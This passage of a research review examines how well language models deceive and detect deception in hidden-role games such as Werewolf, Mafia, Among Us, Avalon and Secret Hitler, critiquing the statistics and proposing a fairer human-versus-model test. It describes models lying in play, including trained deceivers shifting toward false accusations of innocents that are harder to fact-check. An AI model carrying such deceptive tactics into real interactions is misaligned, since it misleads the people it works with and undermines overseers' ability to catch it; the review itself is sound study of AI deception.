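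### Rating every statement in Werewolf

The most detailed measurements come from WOLF, the Werewolf games in which Agarwal and colleagues had models label their own statements. Each game has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. After every statement, each of the other players judges whether it was deceptive and gives it a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1. Each player keeps a running suspicion $D$ of every other player, which changes after each statement to

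$$D_{\text{new}}=0.7\,s+0.3\,D_{\text{old}}.$$

If one player's suspicion of Bob is 0.2 and Bob says something that the player scores at 0.9, the new suspicion is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$. If Bob's next remark is harmless and scores 0.2, suspicion falls to 0.35. Agarwal and colleagues include the old value so that players don't overreact to a single remark, but the last two statements still carry 91% of the weight in the running score. A werewolf who says something suspicious can therefore remove most of the added suspicion with one harmless remark, unless the other players still consider the earlier statement when they score the new one.

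The main result, a precision of 71% to 73% for players' accusations, is only slightly better than chance, because the speakers had labelled 69.4% of their own statements deceptive. A player who accused statements at random would have a precision of about 69.4%, however many it accused. A player who accused every statement would be right 69.4% of the time, well above the 52% accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues report.

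The published counts of individual judgements allow a better check:

| | Speaker labelled the statement deceptive | Speaker labelled it honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer accused** | 702 | 213 |
| **Observer did not** | 526 | 270 |

These counts give a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 57%, compared with the published 72% and 48%. But 71.8% of the statements in the same counts are deceptive, so precision is still only five percentage points above random accusation. Observers showed some skill, though not much, accusing 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones.

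Agarwal and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the base rate. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. It was between 0.55 and 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.26 and 0.29, so the suspicion scores were worse as probability estimates than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

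It isn't clear how much data these results are based on. In the abstract, Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements and say that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. In the results, they report an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would be 3,240 over 100 games, but give the total as 324. Werewolves made 74 of those 324 statements and labelled 56 of them (76%) deceptive. A further breakdown, by type of deception, covers 710 statements, 60% of which the speakers called honest. The 1,711 judgements in the table above would be about five per statement if there were 324 statements, so they may come from about ten games at 32.4 statements each.

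These discrepancies matter because precision should be compared with the base rate of deception in the judgements that produced it. Here that base rate is 71.8%, whereas a precision of 72% would be impressive if only 40% of statements were deceptive.

Using the speakers' own labels as the truth causes a separate problem, because villagers labelled most of their statements deceptive. An observer who trusted an innocent villager therefore usually got marked wrong. A more useful test is whether the WOLF players were more suspicious of werewolves than of everyone else. Observers flagged werewolves' statements 60% of the time and other players' statements 54% of the time on average. They flagged the seer (62%) and the doctor (61%) slightly more often than the werewolves.

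Agarwal and colleagues report that observers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 40.1% of fabrications, and 51.4% of statements that the speaker considered entirely honest. They conclude that other players often miss omissions and flag fabrications more reliably, but the rates for omissions and fabrications show the opposite. There were only 28 fabrications, too few to conclude much in either direction.

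The most encouraging result is the rise in suspicion of werewolves from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. But in a separate breakdown of end-of-game suspicion, villagers suspected werewolves (46%) less than they suspected the seer (54%) or the doctor (52%). Both results could be true if the rise comes mainly from the longer games.

Whatever the players noticed didn't help them much. Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. In an eight-player game with two werewolves and a killing before the first vote, villagers would win 23% of the time (8 games in 35) if lots were drawn each day to decide whom to remove, even without a doctor. The villagers may have done poorly partly because removing a player took a majority, so a divided village removed nobody.

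### One villager's decision in Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) instead reduces Mafia to a single decision. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then speak in two rounds, in random order and in messages of at most 200 characters, before voting simultaneously.

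The detective knows who the mafioso is, and the mafioso normally votes for the detective. The remaining villager therefore casts the deciding vote between two players who accuse each other. A random guess would be right half the time. This vote is a much cleaner measure of detection than a vote in full Mafia, because the villager has nobody to copy and no majority to organise, and the odds of guessing correctly don't change as players die.

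Costa and Vicente gave each model three scores: $m$ for how well it deceives as the mafioso, $d$ for how well it gets its information across as the detective, and $v$ for how well it detects as the villager. If $p$ is the probability that the mafioso wins, the scores are linked by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d).$$

If the detective makes the stronger case by one unit, so that $m-d=-1$, a villager with $v=1$ lets the mafioso win 27% of the time, and one with $v=3$ only 5%. A villager with $v=0$ ignores both arguments, so the mafioso wins half the games.

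They estimated the scores from 14,000 games between ten models, with 100 games for each of 140 combinations of players. The formula predicted results fairly well for combinations they had left out of the estimation. But $v$ measures how strongly the villager follows the better-argued case, even if that case is the mafioso's, so it isn't quite a measure of detection. If the mafioso's case is stronger by one unit, the villager with $v=3$ is wrong 95% of the time.

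Llama 3.1 8B played the detective very poorly and did not reveal its role in 70% of games. When it was the detective and Grok 3 Mini played both other roles, the villager's side won only 28 of 100 games. Grok 3 Mini had the highest $v$ of any model, but as the villager in those games it would have done better by guessing at random.

The raw results are easier to interpret than the scores. Each figure in the table is an average over five pairings of 100 games, and in each pairing a single model plays the other two roles.

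| Model | Mafioso arrested when this model was the villager | Mafioso won when this model was the mafioso |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 36% |

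Costa and Vicente emphasise that Claude Sonnet 4 ranked last as a detector, below models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the margin of error on a difference between two models is about six points, so its average cannot be distinguished from those of the five models above it. The evidence is stronger that it did no better than very small models and about 29 points worse than Grok 3 Mini. The conversations contained enough information for other models to do much better. When Grok 3 Mini played both the mafioso and the detective, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice in 44 of 100 games, Claude Opus 4.1 in 78 and Grok 3 Mini in 92.

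Two transcripts suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 went wrong by giving more weight to how the detective phrased or timed an accusation than to the accusation itself. In one game, the detective, Diana, announced in her first message that she had investigated Bob and that he was the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 called this a bold claim to make so quickly and asked her to justify it. It then said Bob's reply looked defensive and wrote "I'm leaning toward believing Diana", but voted to eliminate her. In another game, the detective was Mistral 7B, playing as Charlie. It also made an accusation, but clumsily referred to itself in the third person. Claude Sonnet 4 found this suspicious and voted to eliminate Charlie.

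The voting format may have made this worse. A vote had to start with a name, with any reasoning after it, so a model that doesn't reason privately had to choose before working anything out. The format can't fully explain the result, since Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 voted in the same way and did much better. Some distrust was also reasonable, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the detective always survives the night. As far as the villager knew, a player claiming to be the detective could have been a mafioso who had killed the real one.

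The results also depended on speaking order, which has nothing to do with honesty. Detectives won 71.7% of games when they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and mafiosos gained six points from speaking last. These effects are larger than the differences between most of the weaker villagers in the table. Costa and Vicente also tried a 12-word prompt in place of their original of about 800 words, and the models' deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only 0.5 ± 0.2. The researchers didn't repeat the detection measurements with the short prompt, so it is unknown whether Claude Sonnet 4 would still come last.

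### Rating impostors and crewmates in Among Us

The claim that newer models improve more at deception rests mainly on Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*. They built a text version of Among Us and filled the seven seats in each game at random from a pool of models. Each model received two chess-style Elo ratings, one from its games as an impostor and one from its games as a crewmate.

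For an impostor rated $R$ facing crewmates with an average rating of $\bar{R}_c$, the usual Elo formula gives an expected chance of winning of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\bar{R}_c-R)/400}}.$$

After the game, the rating changes to

$$R_{\text{new}}=R+K(S-E),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one game can move the rating. With $K=32$, an impostor who beats equally rated crewmates gains 16 points. One who beats crewmates rated 200 points lower gains only about 8, because a win was already likely.

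The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher impostor ratings than the other models, but their crewmate ratings were similar to those of smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection. When Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4 played each other directly, Llama did better as the impostor and Phi-4 did better as the crewmate.

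The two ratings are hard to compare, though, because players on the same side win or lose together and there are more crewmates than impostors. Suppose a game has five crewmates and two impostors, and a team's strength is the average skill of its members. Improving one impostor raises its team's strength by half of the improvement, but improving one crewmate raises its team's strength by only a fifth. The same gain in individual skill would therefore affect an impostor's results 2.5 times as strongly. Crewmate ratings would bunch together, roughly as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found, even if models differed just as much at detecting as at deceiving.

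The researchers rescaled the crewmate ratings because winning as a crewmate is harder in their version, but it isn't clear that this corrects for the unequal team sizes. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, without identifying an impostor. A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out that training data contains a lot of writing about how impostors in Among Us lie. Newer models may simply know more about the game. The commenter suggested giving the game and its roles neutral names, and the researchers agreed to try it.

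*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) avoided the problem of unequal influence by having one model play all four crewmates and another play the single impostor. The 640 games used a small and a large model from each of four families, all from 2024. Crewmates won 60.6% of the games. Larger models had no advantage over smaller ones ($p=0.99$), so these games show no sign that either deception or detection improves with size.

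GPT-4o won the fewest games overall, mostly because it did poorly as a crewmate. Idziejczak and colleagues suggest that it was the most susceptible to deception. That is possible, but completing tasks slowly would also lead to losses as a crewmate. Crewmates also won automatically if a game reached the round limit. As an impostor, GPT-4o spent 76% of its rounds pretending to do tasks and often ran out of time, so other models could beat it without detecting any deception.

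How often crewmates remarked on an impostor's slip is more informative than the win rates. In 31 of the same games, the impostor gave itself away in the chat, either by calling itself the impostor or by admitting that it had faked a task. Crewmates directly remarked on this in only 8 of those games, or 26% (95% interval 14% to 43%). In one of the 8, a player called Dave began a message by describing how Dave the impostor would craft a helpful-sounding reply. Another player pointed this out and the group voted Dave out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 23 of the 31 slips. These were old models, but skilful deception can't easily explain why the detectors overlooked such admissions.

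In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues moved Among Us into Minecraft, where agents receive images and have to walk, kill and do tasks in 3D. They tested twelve models in 1,152 games, pairing every model as impostors with every model as crewmates. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. The 95% interval is wide, at about 0.23 to 0.91, because there were twelve models, but there is no sign that better deceivers were worse at detection.

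A crewmate win in this game is almost no evidence of detection, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. In a separate set of 192 games with two of the models, crewmates won 98 times by finishing their tasks and only 7 times by voting out both impostors. GPT-4.1-mini crewmates won none of their 96 games by voting. Crewmates may have voted out one impostor in games they won through tasks, but the win rate doesn't measure that. The correlation may exist only because some models navigate Minecraft better than others.

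Impostor wins are also a poor measure of lying. Across the 192 games, they correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was nearby (0.43) and showed no correlation with fabricating alibis ($-0.02$). The first figure isn't surprising, since killing is how impostors win, but it means a high win rate can come from well-timed kills.

Ahn and colleagues also varied the software around the model, including how it stored memories and planned. With GPT-4.1-mini playing both sides, changing the crewmates' memory and planning cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. That 35-point drop is about as large as the gap between the best impostor among the twelve models, which won 71% of its games, and the worst, which won 36.5%.

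Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* removes the tasks and the killing, which makes votes easier to interpret. In its four-player word game, three players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. Everyone describes their word, and the group votes on who has the odd one. Impostors won between 28% and 69% of games, depending on the model. Models that were better at identifying the impostor tended to get better results (correlation 0.61, $p$ = 0.17). Although Fu ran 90,720 games, this comparison is inconclusive because it has at most nine data points, one per model.

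How central a player was in the pattern of votes and how well it built a majority were much more closely related (0.87). Detecting the impostor was therefore only part of winning. In similar word games, players see only their own word, so the player with a different word may not know at first that it has something to hide.

### Does deception improve faster than detection?

Agarwal and colleagues make this their guiding hypothesis, but WOLF can't test it because they don't compare models or name the one that played. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do compare models, and their result might have been right for early 2025 despite the problems with the ratings. Later work with better controls doesn't show the same pattern.

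The most useful comparison comes from *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which rated ten models separately on each side of six hidden-role games. The same model filled every seat on its side, so the crewmates' results didn't mix the skill of different models. They also ran each game with random players to measure how far the rules alone favour one side. Some models were stronger on the hidden side and others on the majority side, and this varied from game to game.

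In Resistance, the game that Avalon is based on, GPT-5-mini was rated nearly 700 points higher than the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B at detecting spies as part of the majority (1296 to 603), but only 26 points higher at deceiving as the spies (1076 to 1050). These two models are extreme examples that He, Zhou and Sap picked out, so they don't establish that detection usually improves faster than deception, but they do show that deception doesn't always improve faster.

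Voting accuracy in their Werewolf games also rose with model strength. As villagers, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its daytime votes for a werewolf and GPT-4o cast 76%, compared with 43% for random voting. The four smallest models did no better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B was right only 16% of the time. The experienced human players described earlier also reached 77%, but they played under other rules and against human werewolves, so the match is a coincidence. Some of the improvement probably came from the seer's inspections, since accuracy rose from the first day to the second.

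The Mini-Mafia results can also be used to test the claim. The seven larger models have a higher average success rate than the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both as the mafioso (33% versus 22%) and as the villager (66% versus 56%). The two gains are about the same size, but the spread of success rates differs between the roles. Someone who looked only at Claude Sonnet 4 would conclude that stronger models get better at deceiving but not at detecting, while someone who looked only at Grok 3 Mini would conclude that they improve at both, and about twice as much at detecting.

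Changing the prompt can change how often the same model wins as a deceiver or as a detector. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini play Werewolf against itself and write a strategy guide from the records of those games. Werewolves given the guide won 67% of games instead of 37%, and villagers given it won 72% instead of 63%. A tester who compared only the results with and without the guide might think that deception had improved about three times as much as detection, although the model hadn't changed.

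Villagers played much worse with a different guide, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules without playing. It advised them to cast trial votes to see who would defend the accused. Villagers who followed it put 48% of their votes on a werewolf, down from 68%, and their win rate fell from 63% to 40%. A low detection rate may therefore be due as much to a bad instruction as to the model, and researchers can't separate the two causes by testing only one prompt.

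Training gives the clearest evidence against the claim. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three hidden-role games. It first imitated winning players and then learned from nothing but wins and losses against another model, Gemma-3-27B. They tested it on those three games and three others, against both Gemma-3-27B and a model it had never met. These are its win rates before and after the second stage, over all six games:

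| Trained model's side | Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, which has to detect | Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, which has to detect | Unfamiliar model | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, which has to deceive | Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side, which has to deceive | Unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model improved slightly more at deceiving than at detecting deception when it played Gemma-3-27B, the opponent it trained with. When it played the unfamiliar opponent, it kept its whole gain at detecting but had no gain at deceiving. It seems to have learned what fooled Gemma-3-27B in particular. A test that used only the training opponent would have supported the claim that deception improves faster than detection.

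After training, the share of the model's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% to 82% in the games it had trained on and from 47% to 64% in the others. Much of what the majority learned was to share information and act on it together, so better lie detection doesn't explain all of the gain. In Werewolf, seers revealed their inspections 63% of the time, up from 35%, and the villagers, all copies of the same model, voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. This coordination might not work as well in a group of strangers.

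The deceivers' tactics also changed after training. They said fewer things they knew to be false (8% of their statements, down from 13%) but more often accused players they knew to be innocent (34%, up from 22%). This matters for anyone who plans to catch deceivers by checking facts, because such an accusation is harder to disprove than a false alibi. He, Li and colleagues used a language model to label these statements and didn't have people check its labels.

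None of these comparisons includes the strongest models now available. The most recent models that Ahn and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, are already some way behind those, and the Minecraft games barely measured detection. A gap between deception and detection could still appear in newer models, but the results so far give no good reason to assume it has.

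## Running one detector on human and machine deceivers

The most direct way to compare human and machine deceivers is to run the same detector on both. Kao and colleagues did this with Mafia transcripts and concluded that models deceive better than people. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* did it with Avalon and reached the opposite conclusion. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, also considers models worse deceivers than people in Secret Hitler, but did not score both with the same detector. The Mafia and Avalon results probably conflict less than they appear to, because the Mafia result is compatible with no difference between models and people, and because the detectors had very different evidence.

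### GPT-4-Turbo reading Mafia games

Kao and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o play 35 ten-player games of Mafia, with two mafia in each. They compared these with 28 of the 44 human games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected, excluding the rest because players hadn't voted or had technical problems. They gave GPT-4-Turbo each game up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on, and each time asked it to identify the two mafia players.

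Across all days, the detector identified at least one mafia member in 52.3% of cases in the model games and 58.6% in the human games. Random guessing also works better in the human games (40.3% against 37.8%) because they had slightly fewer players. The detector therefore beat chance by 14.5 percentage points in the model games and 18.3 in the human games, a difference of 3.8 points.

These percentages pool repeated judgements of the same games, so a single day gives a cleaner comparison. On day one, the detector named a mafia member in 11 of 35 model games and 13 of 28 human games. The difference and its 95% margin of error are

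$$0.464-0.314\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.314\times0.686}{35}+\frac{0.464\times0.536}{28}}\;=\;0.15\pm0.24.$$

People could be anywhere from 39 points easier to catch than models to 9 points harder. The detector scored 31% in the model games, below the 38% expected from guessing. It apparently couldn't tell who was mafia in these games on day one, so it's hard to credit the GPT-4o mafia with fooling it.

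Kao and colleagues write in their abstract that the result holds "regardless of the game days", but the order reverses on day four, when the detector caught the deceiver in 7 of 9 model games and 5 of 8 human games. The claim of consistency is therefore wrong, though there are far too few games to show that models had become easier to catch.

A difference in the rules may explain the rest of the gap. The model games open with a day of discussion, whereas the human games open with a killing, so by the end of any given day the human games have had one more night victim. That victim can't be mafia, which leaves fewer suspects.

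The guessing rates below assume that the guesser rules out every night victim. For the human games, they also assume an even mix of nine- and ten-player games with two mafia each, which is close to the real average.

| End of day | Model games: detector | Model games: guessing | Human games: detector | Human games: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% (11 of 35) | 38% | 46% (13 of 28) | 44% |
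| 2 | 51% (18 of 35) | 42% | 57% (16 of 28) | 49% |
| 3 | 69% (22 of 32) | 46% | 74% (17 of 23) | 56% |
| 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 52% | 63% (5 of 8) | 65% |
| All | 52% (58 of 111) | 43% | 59% (51 of 87) | 51% |

Against this standard, the detector beat guessing by about 10 points in the model games and 8 in the human games. The two-point difference is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that people are harder to catch. But the original ordering depends on a chance rate that doesn't account for who has died.

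Even a large and reliable gap would have been hard to interpret, because Kao and colleagues replaced the bystanders as well as the mafia. A detector has to tell the two apart, so it can fail because the mafia seem innocent or because the bystanders seem guilty. In one model game, GPT-4-Turbo accused a bystander, saying he was defensive and tried to direct suspicion at others. Kao and colleagues take this as a sign that the mafia blended in well, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o sounds like a stereotypical mafia member whatever its role.

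In another example from Kao and colleagues, the mistake seems to come more from the detector's poor reasoning than from the deceiver's skill. GPT-4-Turbo correctly named River as mafia, then named Elliot as River's partner, partly because Elliot had accused River and voted against him. They point out that mafia members don't usually do that to each other.

The model transcripts are also much longer. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's. Multiplying by the number of messages gives roughly 29,500 words per model game and 430 per human game. Kao and colleagues argued that the long transcripts hadn't overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But accuracy should rise anyway as the victims accumulate. Players also learned the role of everyone they voted out. Kao and colleagues hid those roles from the detector, but if they left the players'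 later messages alone, a remark such as "we got one" would have revealed a hidden role, and the models wrote so much more that they had far more chances to make one.

Text length could bias the result in either direction, because longer text may contain more slips but may also make the important ones harder to notice. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of messages that models wrote in Chinese Werewolf, adjusts for text length and for which model wrote the message before looking for language associated with a role. A comparison between people and models needs controls at least this careful.

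### How GRAIL calculates who is evil

GRAIL, the Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, uses a language model to handle the chat and a separate calculation to track how likely each player is to be evil. It always plays on the good side, in a version with four good players, two evil players and no Merlin.

The researchers use a puzzle to show why they separated the two jobs. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest together and it fails, and then Carol and Dave go on one that also fails. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve must be good, and each of the others has a 50% chance of being evil. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed to work out that Eve was good.

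GRAIL does this kind of reasoning with a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities to functions, called factors, that score how well their possible values fit together. The unknowns here are the players' roles. Let $r_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is evil and 0 if not. The score for a complete assignment of roles $r$ is

$$S(r)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_i r_i=2\Big]\;\prod_i f(r_i\mid\text{record})\;p(r_i).$$

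The first factor is 1 if the assignment has exactly two evil players and 0 otherwise. Strong evidence against two players therefore lowers suspicion of everyone else. The second factor, $f$, is a small neural network's estimate of how well the role fits the record of who went on each quest, who voted for the team and whether the quest succeeded. The researchers trained this network on over 100,000 games from two Avalon websites, using the moves but not the chat.

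To get a probability $b_i$ that player $i$ is evil, GRAIL compares the best-scoring assignment in which that player is evil with the best one in which the player is good:

$$b_i=\frac{\max_{r:\,r_i=1}S(r)}{\max_{r:\,r_i=1}S(r)+\max_{r:\,r_i=0}S(r)}.$$

GRAIL approximates these maximums by repeatedly passing values between the players' roles and the factors until the values settle. It always approves the first team, and votes for a later team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

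GRAIL uses the chat to set $p(r_i)$, the language prior. Because language models are unreliable with exact probabilities, the model reads the messages and classifies only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL converts "up" into a prior probability of $0.5+\beta$, "down" into $0.5-\beta$ and "same" into 0.5. If Alice is otherwise at 50% and $\beta$ is 0.1, suspicious talk moves her to 60%. The researchers kept $\beta$ close to zero early in the game, when there is little evidence, and increased it later. They also used lower values with small language models because these judged the chat less accurately.

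Most of GRAIL's skill seems to come from the record of play. It still won 75% of its games without the language prior and with only an 8-billion-parameter model writing its messages. When the researchers used a 405-billion-parameter model and varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.25, the accuracy of its probabilities stayed between 88% and 90%. GRAIL therefore mainly tests whether evil players reveal themselves through their actions, and only secondarily whether their lies are convincing.

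### GRAIL against models and against people

The researchers first ran teams of four good agents against two evil agents, with 20 games for each pairing. They then recruited 44 students for games against people. In each game, two people played evil, and one played good alongside three AI agents. Each group played once with GRAIL and once with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in random order. To hide the agents, the researchers ran two groups of three in the same room, so everyone would see six people and assume they were playing one six-player game.

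| Good team's agents | Wins against ReCon | Wins against DeepSeek-R1 | Wins against o4-mini | Average of the three | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% | 68% | 67% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% | 27% | 27% |

(ReCon is a prompting method, which ran on GPT-4.1 here.)

GRAIL won 10 of its 15 games against people, and o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold ($p=0.054$), so GRAIL is probably the better teammate, but 15 games each are too few to be sure. The researchers had wanted to use DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two reasoning models, but switched to o4-mini because DeepSeek-R1 was too slow and unreliable to run live.

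In the last two columns, both kinds of agent won almost exactly as often against people as against the average model team. The closeness is partly luck, and having a person on the good side also affects the results. Still, these win rates don't suggest that human evil players were unusually hard to beat. Against GRAIL, they did worse than ReCon and better than o4-mini.

The argument that humans deceive better than models relies instead on GRAIL's probabilities. Against models, these separated good players from evil ones with high confidence by the end of a long game. Against people, they still clearly separated the two groups, but without the peaks at high confidence. The researchers infer that "human players are more competent in deception than LLM agents", based on a comparison of plots, and don't quantify the difference.

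A more mundane explanation is the evil models' prompt, which said their "default choice should be to fail the mission" unless they had a compelling strategic reason not to. A detector that works from quest results can easily identify an evil player who sabotages every quest. A person may let the first quest succeed to earn some trust, then sabotage a later one, but a different prompt might have led a model to do the same. GRAIL's unfamiliarity with human play is a less likely explanation, since its neural network learned from games between people.

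The researchers warn that differences between the good and evil agents' prompts hinder a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that GRAIL often argues unpersuasively and that people can easily recognise it by its repetitive messages.

The human games allow one useful comparison of detectors, because GRAIL and the human good players were both judging human deceivers during live play. When a vote against a proposed team is treated as a prediction that it contains an evil player, GRAIL's votes had a higher F-score than the human good players' votes ($p=0.007$). But people don't vote only on their suspicions. Evil wins if five teams in a row are rejected, so a good player may knowingly approve a doubtful team, and this measure would count that as a failure to detect.

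### Models as fascists in Secret Hitler

Bauer tested five open models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, in five-player games of Secret Hitler. Each model played at least 100 games with four simple bots. The bots kept a reputation score for every other player and chose moves partly at random, while a language model wrote their messages. For comparison, Bauer used about 1,000 human games from a Secret Hitler website, most of them with seven experienced players.

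Bauer proposes two measures of detection. Role identification accuracy is the share of a player's private guesses about other players' roles that are correct:

$$\text{RIA}=\frac{\text{correct role guesses}}{\text{all role guesses}}.$$

"Unknown" is an allowed answer but counts as wrong, so a model that often gives it will score badly even if its accusations are good. When playing as liberals, the models scored between 14.4% and 44.3%. Bauer compares this with 37.5% for assigning the roles at random. Calling everyone a liberal would score 50%, higher than any of the models, because two of the four other players are also liberals.

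The second measure, deception retention, is meant to capture how well a fascist or Hitler stays hidden. After each round, a detector guesses the player's role. The guess counts as 1 (a success for the deceiver) if it is "liberal" or "unknown", 0 if it is exactly right, and 0.5 if it confuses an ordinary fascist with Hitler. With $N$ guesses scored $d_1,\dots,d_N$, the rate is

$$\text{DRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i.$$

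This number should also be compared with a chance rate. An outside reader who guesses at random, in proportion to the roles in a five-player game, says "liberal" three times in five and picks the wrong fascist role one time in five. The deceiver then scores $0.6+0.2\times0.5=0.7$ without deceiving anyone. A detector that always answers "unknown" would give every deceiver a perfect score.

Bauer used Llama 3.3 70B as the detector. Retention fell as games went on, and the reasoning models did worse than the others, partly because they sometimes posted their private reasoning in the public chat. These leaks depend on the software around the model, so catching a model this way is very little evidence that anyone can spot its lies. Retention is the one measure that could have compared human and machine deceivers under the same detector, but Bauer gives no retention rate for people.

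The comparison with people relies mostly on how long games lasted. Games with a model averaged 7.6 to 8.4 rounds, compared with 12.9 for human games. Bauer attributes the difference to models failing to sustain deception as fascists, but this doesn't follow, because the averages include games in which the model was a liberal. The human games also had more players, who rejected proposed governments more often, and each rejection uses up a round.

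The way games ended points in the other direction. Between 56% and 68% of the games with a model ended when the players elected Hitler as chancellor, compared with about half of the human games. Liberals found and killed Hitler in 4% to 10% of the games with a model and 14% of the human ones. When a game is short because the liberals elected Hitler, the hidden side has fooled them, though they may have been easy to fool.

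Results also depended heavily on which hidden role the model had. DeepSeek's R1 Distill 70B won 97% of its games as Hitler but 59% as the ordinary fascist, even though those two players win and lose together. Bauer thinks this is because Hitler mainly has to seem agreeable, which chatbots do naturally, while the other fascist has to actively manipulate people. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a model can win often in a hidden role without being good at lying.

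### Why the answers differ

The three comparisons have little in common apart from the question:

| | Mafia | Avalon | Secret Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceivers | GPT-4o | ReCon on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini | Five open models |
| Human deceivers | Paid strangers | Student volunteers | Experienced players |
| Innocent players facing the models | GPT-4o | GRAIL agents | Simple bots |
| Innocent players facing the people | People | Three GRAIL agents and a person | People |
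| Main evidence of guilt | Chat and votes | Quest results and votes | Policies, votes and chat |
| Measure behind the conclusion | Naming two suspects | Sharpness of probabilities | Length of games |
| Who looks easier to catch | People | Models | Models |

The choice of human players alone could produce this pattern. The Mafia players were strangers with no bonus for winning, and the Secret Hitler players were regulars on a competitive website. A mediocre deceiver could easily beat the strangers and lose to the regulars.

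The kind of evidence probably matters as well. In Mafia, the detector can check a player's words only against votes and deaths, which favors a model that writes fluently. In Avalon, a failed quest is evidence against the players who went on it, however well they explain it. Models may well be harder than people to catch from their words but easier to catch from their moves. If so, both conclusions could be right about their own game.

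GRAIL's results hint at this. Adding the language prior changed its probabilities more when the evil players were people than when they were models, as we would expect if people's messages revealed more. But the models' moves had already brought GRAIL's probabilities close to certainty, so their messages could change them less. We can't separate these explanations using the published plots. A Princeton thesis also found that AI agents hurt evil teams in Avalon, which could equally be because they make weak moves or because they lie poorly.

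The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With Bauer's plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B won 55% of its games as the ordinary fascist, close to the 58% for expert human players. When Bauer told it to reason before acting, it won about 32%. None of the models used as deceivers is a current frontier model, so even a clear result for them might not apply to frontier models.

### A fairer comparison

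Some of this could easily be checked with existing transcripts, since Kao and colleagues released their model games and the human games are public. A tester could delete the chat from both sets, leave the votes and deaths, and run the detector again. If the gap stayed the same, the mafia's words would not explain it. Starting every transcript after the same number of night victims would remove the difference in the rules. But reprocessing can't remove the differences between the human and model innocent players.

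One detector can be tested on human and machine deceivers under the same conditions only if people and models play in the same games. Suppose each game of Mafia has four people and four models, and the organisers draw the two mafia members at random. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 consist of one person and one model. In those games, the same conversation includes both kinds of deceiver, along with three innocent people and three innocent models.

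The detector should give a probability of being mafia for every player, at a fixed point such as just before the first vote, and shouldn't take part in the game. (GRAIL's votes affect which quests happen, so its successes change the evidence it sees later.) Let $s_M$ and $s_H$ be its suspicion of the model and the human mafia member, and $\bar{s}_m$ and $\bar{s}_h$ its average suspicion of the innocent models and people. The quantity of interest is

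$$D=(s_M-\bar{s}_m)-(s_H-\bar{s}_h).$$

If $D$ is positive, the detector could more easily tell the deceptive model from innocent models than the deceptive human from innocent humans. Subtracting the averages cancels out any general distrust of machines.

If $D$ really favours one kind of deceiver in 60% of such games, a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would need about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2\approx194$$

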